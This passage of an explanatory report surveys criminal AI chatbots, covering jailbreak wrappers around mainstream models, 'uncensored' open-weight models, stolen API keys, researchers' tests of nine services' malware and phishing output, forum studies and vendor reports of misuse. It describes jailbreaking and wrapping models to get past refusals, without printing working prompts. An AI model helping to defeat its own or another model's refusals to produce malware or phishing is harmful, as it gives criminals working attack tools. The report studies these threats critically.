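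Cost is now the better reason to sell a wrapper. A large open-weight model needs expensive servers, and the seller pays for them even when no customer is using the chatbot. A wrapper's seller pays the AI company only for the requests he sends, and he may pay even less if he uses someone else's account. The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market in stolen API keys, whose owners are billed for the thieves' use. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found one forum seller offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another offering cheap access to several models. Sophos had not checked that the access worked. If it does, wrapper sellers could also lose customers, because criminals could buy access to a mainstream model directly.

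Sellers can also pay another company per request to run open-weight models. Kriminal gets Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, and KawaiiGPT uses DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 without requiring users to download them. This saves sellers the cost of servers, but the company can still close their accounts.

Running a model privately removes the dependence on a mainstream provider. FreedomGPT, built on an open-weight model, was still working in March 2024 after three services based on OpenAI's Davinci models had stopped. Sophos considered Luciferus more stable than a jailbreak, which a provider could block at any time. This advantage grows as open-weight models improve, but sellers also face more competition. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face labelled with terms such as "uncensored", which people or programs had downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. The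 counts do not show how many of the models work well or how many of the downloads were for crime. In October a company called Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its openly sold "unrestricted AI", according to Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*.

Wrappers were still common in mid-2026. Rapid7's June survey found that most services relied on jailbreaks, wrappers or adapted open-weight models, and that some of the most expensive ones claimed to run models themselves. That survey, the work on Kriminal and the test of Luciferus all came before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's files, so they cannot show whether sellers have begun to switch to it.

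## How much the tools helped criminals

A tool gives a criminal uplift if it lets them do something they could not do as quickly or cheaply, or at all, with what they already had. In 2023, criminals could already put innocent-looking requests to ChatGPT, copy jailbreaks from forums, download open-weight models, or buy finished malware and phishing kits (ready-made sets of fake web pages and messages). A chatbot that writes usable phishing emails offers little to someone who has a folder of old ones, but more to someone who cannot write in the victim's language.

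How much a tool helped also depends on what it is compared with. A wrapper around GPT-3.5 may be no more useful to criminals than GPT-3.5, even if GPT-3.5 is a great improvement on whatever they used before.

### Tests of nine services in 2023

In September and October 2023, Lin and colleagues tested the output of the nine services they had obtained. They sent every service the same 31 requests, three times each, taken from screenshots in sellers' advertisements. Twenty-one of the requests were for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. Sellers presumably advertise with requests that their chatbots handle well, so this choice probably favoured the services.

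The table gives the results for code. An answer could fail because it contained no code or because the code did not compile, meaning a computer could not turn it into a program it could run. Both columns show shares of all answers. The last two rows are averages for the free chatbots that the researchers found on Poe and FlowGPT.

| Service | Price | Contained code | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 78% | 67% |
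| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 100% | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 100% | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 89% | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 52% | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 35% | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 90% | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 24% | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 14% | 5% |
| Free chatbots on FlowGPT | Free | 45% | 30% |
| Free chatbots on Poe | Free | 37% | 26% |

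Price did not predict quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and reached 22%, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and reached 57%. The backend model doesn't explain the differences either, since EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5. XXXGPT's answers rarely contained any code, so its jailbreak probably failed to get past the model's refusals.

The nine services averaged 37%, not far above the free chatbots. Three of the four best services ran on OpenAI's Davinci models. Customers of those three got better code than the free chatbots usually wrote, but they could have got the same from OpenAI directly.

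Compiling is also weak evidence that a program works as malware. Two security professionals examined 30 programs that had compiled and raised no alarm on VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus products. They judged 26 malicious and four harmless. Lin and colleagues did not use the programs against protected computers, so antivirus software might still have stopped them once they were running.

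The researchers pointed out that chatbots were cheaper than conventional malware. A worm called Charybdis sold for $399, twice the price of the most expensive chatbot. But Charybdis was a finished program, whereas the chatbots' code often failed to compile and buyers had to know enough to repair it.

The services did worst when the request concerned a specific security flaw. Lin and colleagues asked for programs to exploit two real flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. They ran the 22 that compiled against a copy of the system, and none worked. Only five contained the right type of attack, and many of the others just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. The requests had contained little more than a link to that page, which a chatbot without web access cannot open. Seven of 39 programs succeeded against WebGoat, a practice system with deliberate weaknesses,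 so some of the services could write simple textbook attacks.

These results are for models from 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because, according to Sophos, the company had judged it about as good as highly skilled researchers at finding software flaws and combining them into attacks.

### Did the phishing emails fool anyone?

Lin and colleagues ran a test on American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks. They dropped 17 participants who had rushed or left questions blank, and kept the answers of the other 83. Each participant saw nine emails from a pool of 90: 30 written by criminal chatbots, 30 phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5, and 30 genuine emails from the energy company Enron.

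Participants recognised 78% of the chatbot emails as phishing (192 of 246), compared with 69% of the older phishing emails (174 of 251). They also recognised 73% of the chatbot-made fake websites, compared with 58% of the older ones. On these figures, a criminal who switched from old phishing emails to a criminal chatbot would have fooled fewer people. However, participants also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing. They knew they were looking for fraud, and people reading their own email are usually less suspicious.

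The researchers hid the sender addresses and web links because the chatbots had supplied only the text and the page design. This made the comparison fairer but less realistic, since an odd address in a real inbox can reveal that a well-written email is fake.

The two sets of phishing emails also differed in the kind of fraud they attempted. About 77% of the chatbot emails pressed the reader for account details, a transfer or something similar, and participants often said this urgency made them suspicious. Only 30% of the older emails pressed the reader this way. Most of the others invited the reader to reply or open an attachment. The chatbots may therefore have done badly because of the sellers' sample requests, and a criminal could have asked the same chatbot for a calmer email.

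The test also did not measure time or cost. KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* cites research in Harvard Business Review that found AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95% with equal or better success. If so, AI helps phishers mainly by letting them send more messages, and they could get that help from a mainstream model.

### What criminals wrote about the tools

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that criminals were using AI. They searched the Cambridge archive for words related to AI and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. The search words included "model" and "prompt", which also matched many unrelated conversations. Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They chose 600 at random, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as discussions of coding or hacking with AI.

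About a fifth of the language model's picks were irrelevant. On their own, the picks would also have made AI coding look far more common on the forums than it was. The random samples contained other uses that the model had missed.

Forum members asked for free access to criminal chatbots, speculated about the future of hacking, and excitedly posted excerpts in which a chatbot talked about crime in general terms. Many reviewers did not find the services particularly useful. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned from them or used them to build working tools. Discussion declined from early 2024 as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

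Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, often in their day jobs or hobbies. One user wrote that without basic knowledge of code, "you won't know what part of the code broke". Beginners got more from the ready-made scripts that had circulated on forums for years. AI had made more difference in businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, but users there still reported a lot of manual work and falling returns.

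This argument rests partly on criminals' silence, and people who profit from a method have reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that people normally sell guides, add-ons and services for a useful tool, and they found no such trade around AI for running cybercrime operations.

They also found that refusals were working better than many people assumed. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. That may have made a well-maintained wrapper more valuable than in 2023, when free jailbreaks were plentiful. This would fit Ciancaglini and Sancho's observation that the market had consolidated by the end of 2025 around durable jailbreak-as-a-service providers.

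The researchers advised industry "don't panic yet", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. They saw a more immediate danger in companies adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

Kaspersky's *Cybercrime AI experimentation in the dark web* (2024) counted nearly 3,000 dark web posts in 2023 about illegal uses of ChatGPT and other AI tools. These posts peaked in March, months before WormGPT went on sale, so sales of criminal chatbots probably didn't cause the peak. Another 3,000 posts offered stolen or bulk-registered ChatGPT accounts. Kaspersky analyst Alisa Kulishenko expected AI to make it easier to get into cybercrime, but thought it unlikely to revolutionise attacks in 2024.

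Sophos returned to the forums a year after its 2023 survey. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reports fewer than 150 posts about LLMs in a year on one large Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Sophos had listed ten criminal chatbots in 2023 and now found only three new ones. One had a dead link, the second was apparently unfinished, and a user dismissed the third as no different from ordinary ChatGPT. But Sophos saw a small shift towards using AI for spam, gathering information about targets and searching large amounts of data.

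By spring 2026, Sophos said AI had become a prominent topic on the forums and noticed more advertisements for people who could write prompts or run AI tools for others. Some members worried that AI would take away their work as malware writers. Sellers had also begun to use AI as a selling point for older products. One offered an update of Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling computers after a break-in, with a connection to Claude. Sophos had not verified what the advertised tools could do, but thought the connection added convenience more than any new technique.

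### What the alarming numbers count

KELA, which sells intelligence about criminal forums, recorded 1,632 mentions of "dark AI" tools in 2023 and 5,214 in 2024. A mention may be an advertisement, a request for a free copy, a joke or a complaint from a cheated buyer, so a wave of scams would raise the count just as a wave of successful crimes would. KELA's figures seem to conflict with the decline that Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge saw from early 2024, but both may be right. KELA counted mentions, while the Cambridge researchers followed discussions, and KELA included Telegram channels, where sellers repeat their advertisements.

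KELA wrote that many of these tools turn out to be scams. SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) omits that warning but quotes KELA's research lead on "a seismic shift in the cyber threat landscape" and the need for AI-driven defences.

Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, found that posts about AI tools in the places it watched rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, an increase of more than 3,800% (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). The starting number was tiny, and the count covered much more than chatbots, including faked voices and automated call centres. Most of the offers were for jailbroken or stolen accounts on mainstream services, priced from 10 cents each.

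Such a count is also inflated because one service can produce many posts. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser explained that sellers advertise on forums, websites and Telegram at once so that they can carry on if one channel closes. WormGPT was the leading name among the chatbots, but several operators used that name, and CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) notes that some of them took payment and provided nothing.

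Alarm about criminal chatbots brings customers to their sellers, customers and press coverage to security companies, and readers to news sites. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Yet security companies also did much of the debunking. Trend Micro doubted the new models within weeks of their appearance, and ThreatDown traced Kriminal to Grok. ThreatDown also announced its 2026 report under the title *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) and told organisations they had six months left to prepare. A company's headline can be a poor guide to its technical findings, which are usually easier to check.

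### Criminals who use mainstream models directly

Public forums show only part of cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or the larger gangs. Flashpoint, another company that monitors criminals, reported in 2026 that more of them were running automated tools on their own machines and needed underground networks less. Such activity leaves few forum posts for researchers to count.

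AI companies keep records of what their users ask for, so they can see some activity that doesn't appear on the forums. In August 2026 OpenAI closed a network of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to organised scammers in Southeast Asia. Bîzgă (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* that the group ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. It used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations, write promotional material and help with internal administration. OpenAI also found signs that some workers in the scam compounds were trafficking victims.

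In an earlier case, a fake dating agency run from Cambodia targeted young men in Indonesia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its operators combined ChatGPT with an automated chatbot that talked to the victims. Translation and friendly conversation are ordinary uses of a mainstream model, so these criminals had no obvious need for WormGPT.

Other criminals have used AI for the break-ins themselves. In 2025 Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which criminals used its programming tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services (HSToday, *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) again lists financially motivated criminals among the people who had used Claude for attacks in the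 previous six months. Some had acted alone against several victims, and Anthropic said such campaigns would have taken teams of skilled people a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. None of these attackers had used Anthropic's most powerful models.

This is better evidence of use than a forum post, but the companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic's comparison with a skilled team is its own estimate. A handful of serious cases doesn't contradict the finding that most forum members got little out of AI before 2026.

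OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gain no new offensive capability from the company's models. Working faster can still help criminals considerably. If one person can run an extortion campaign that used to take a team, more people can attempt one, even though the type of attack isn't new. Researchers disagree about how much skill a criminal needs to benefit. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes criminals of low to middling skill assembling working tools with LLMs, while Hughes and colleagues found that beginners gained little.

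The fake brands do not settle that disagreement. When a seller takes the money and disappears, it shows that buyers wanted such a tool and could not judge the offer. A disguised wrapper can do roughly what its backend model can do, so Kriminal was no less capable after it was exposed as Grok. Criminals who understand AI are also the least likely to buy from either kind of seller. According to KELA, the ransomware group Kill Security mocked a seller who was asking $200 for WormGPT, leaked the tool's prompt for free, and then told other criminals to use FlowGPT, jailbreak a mainstream model or train their own.
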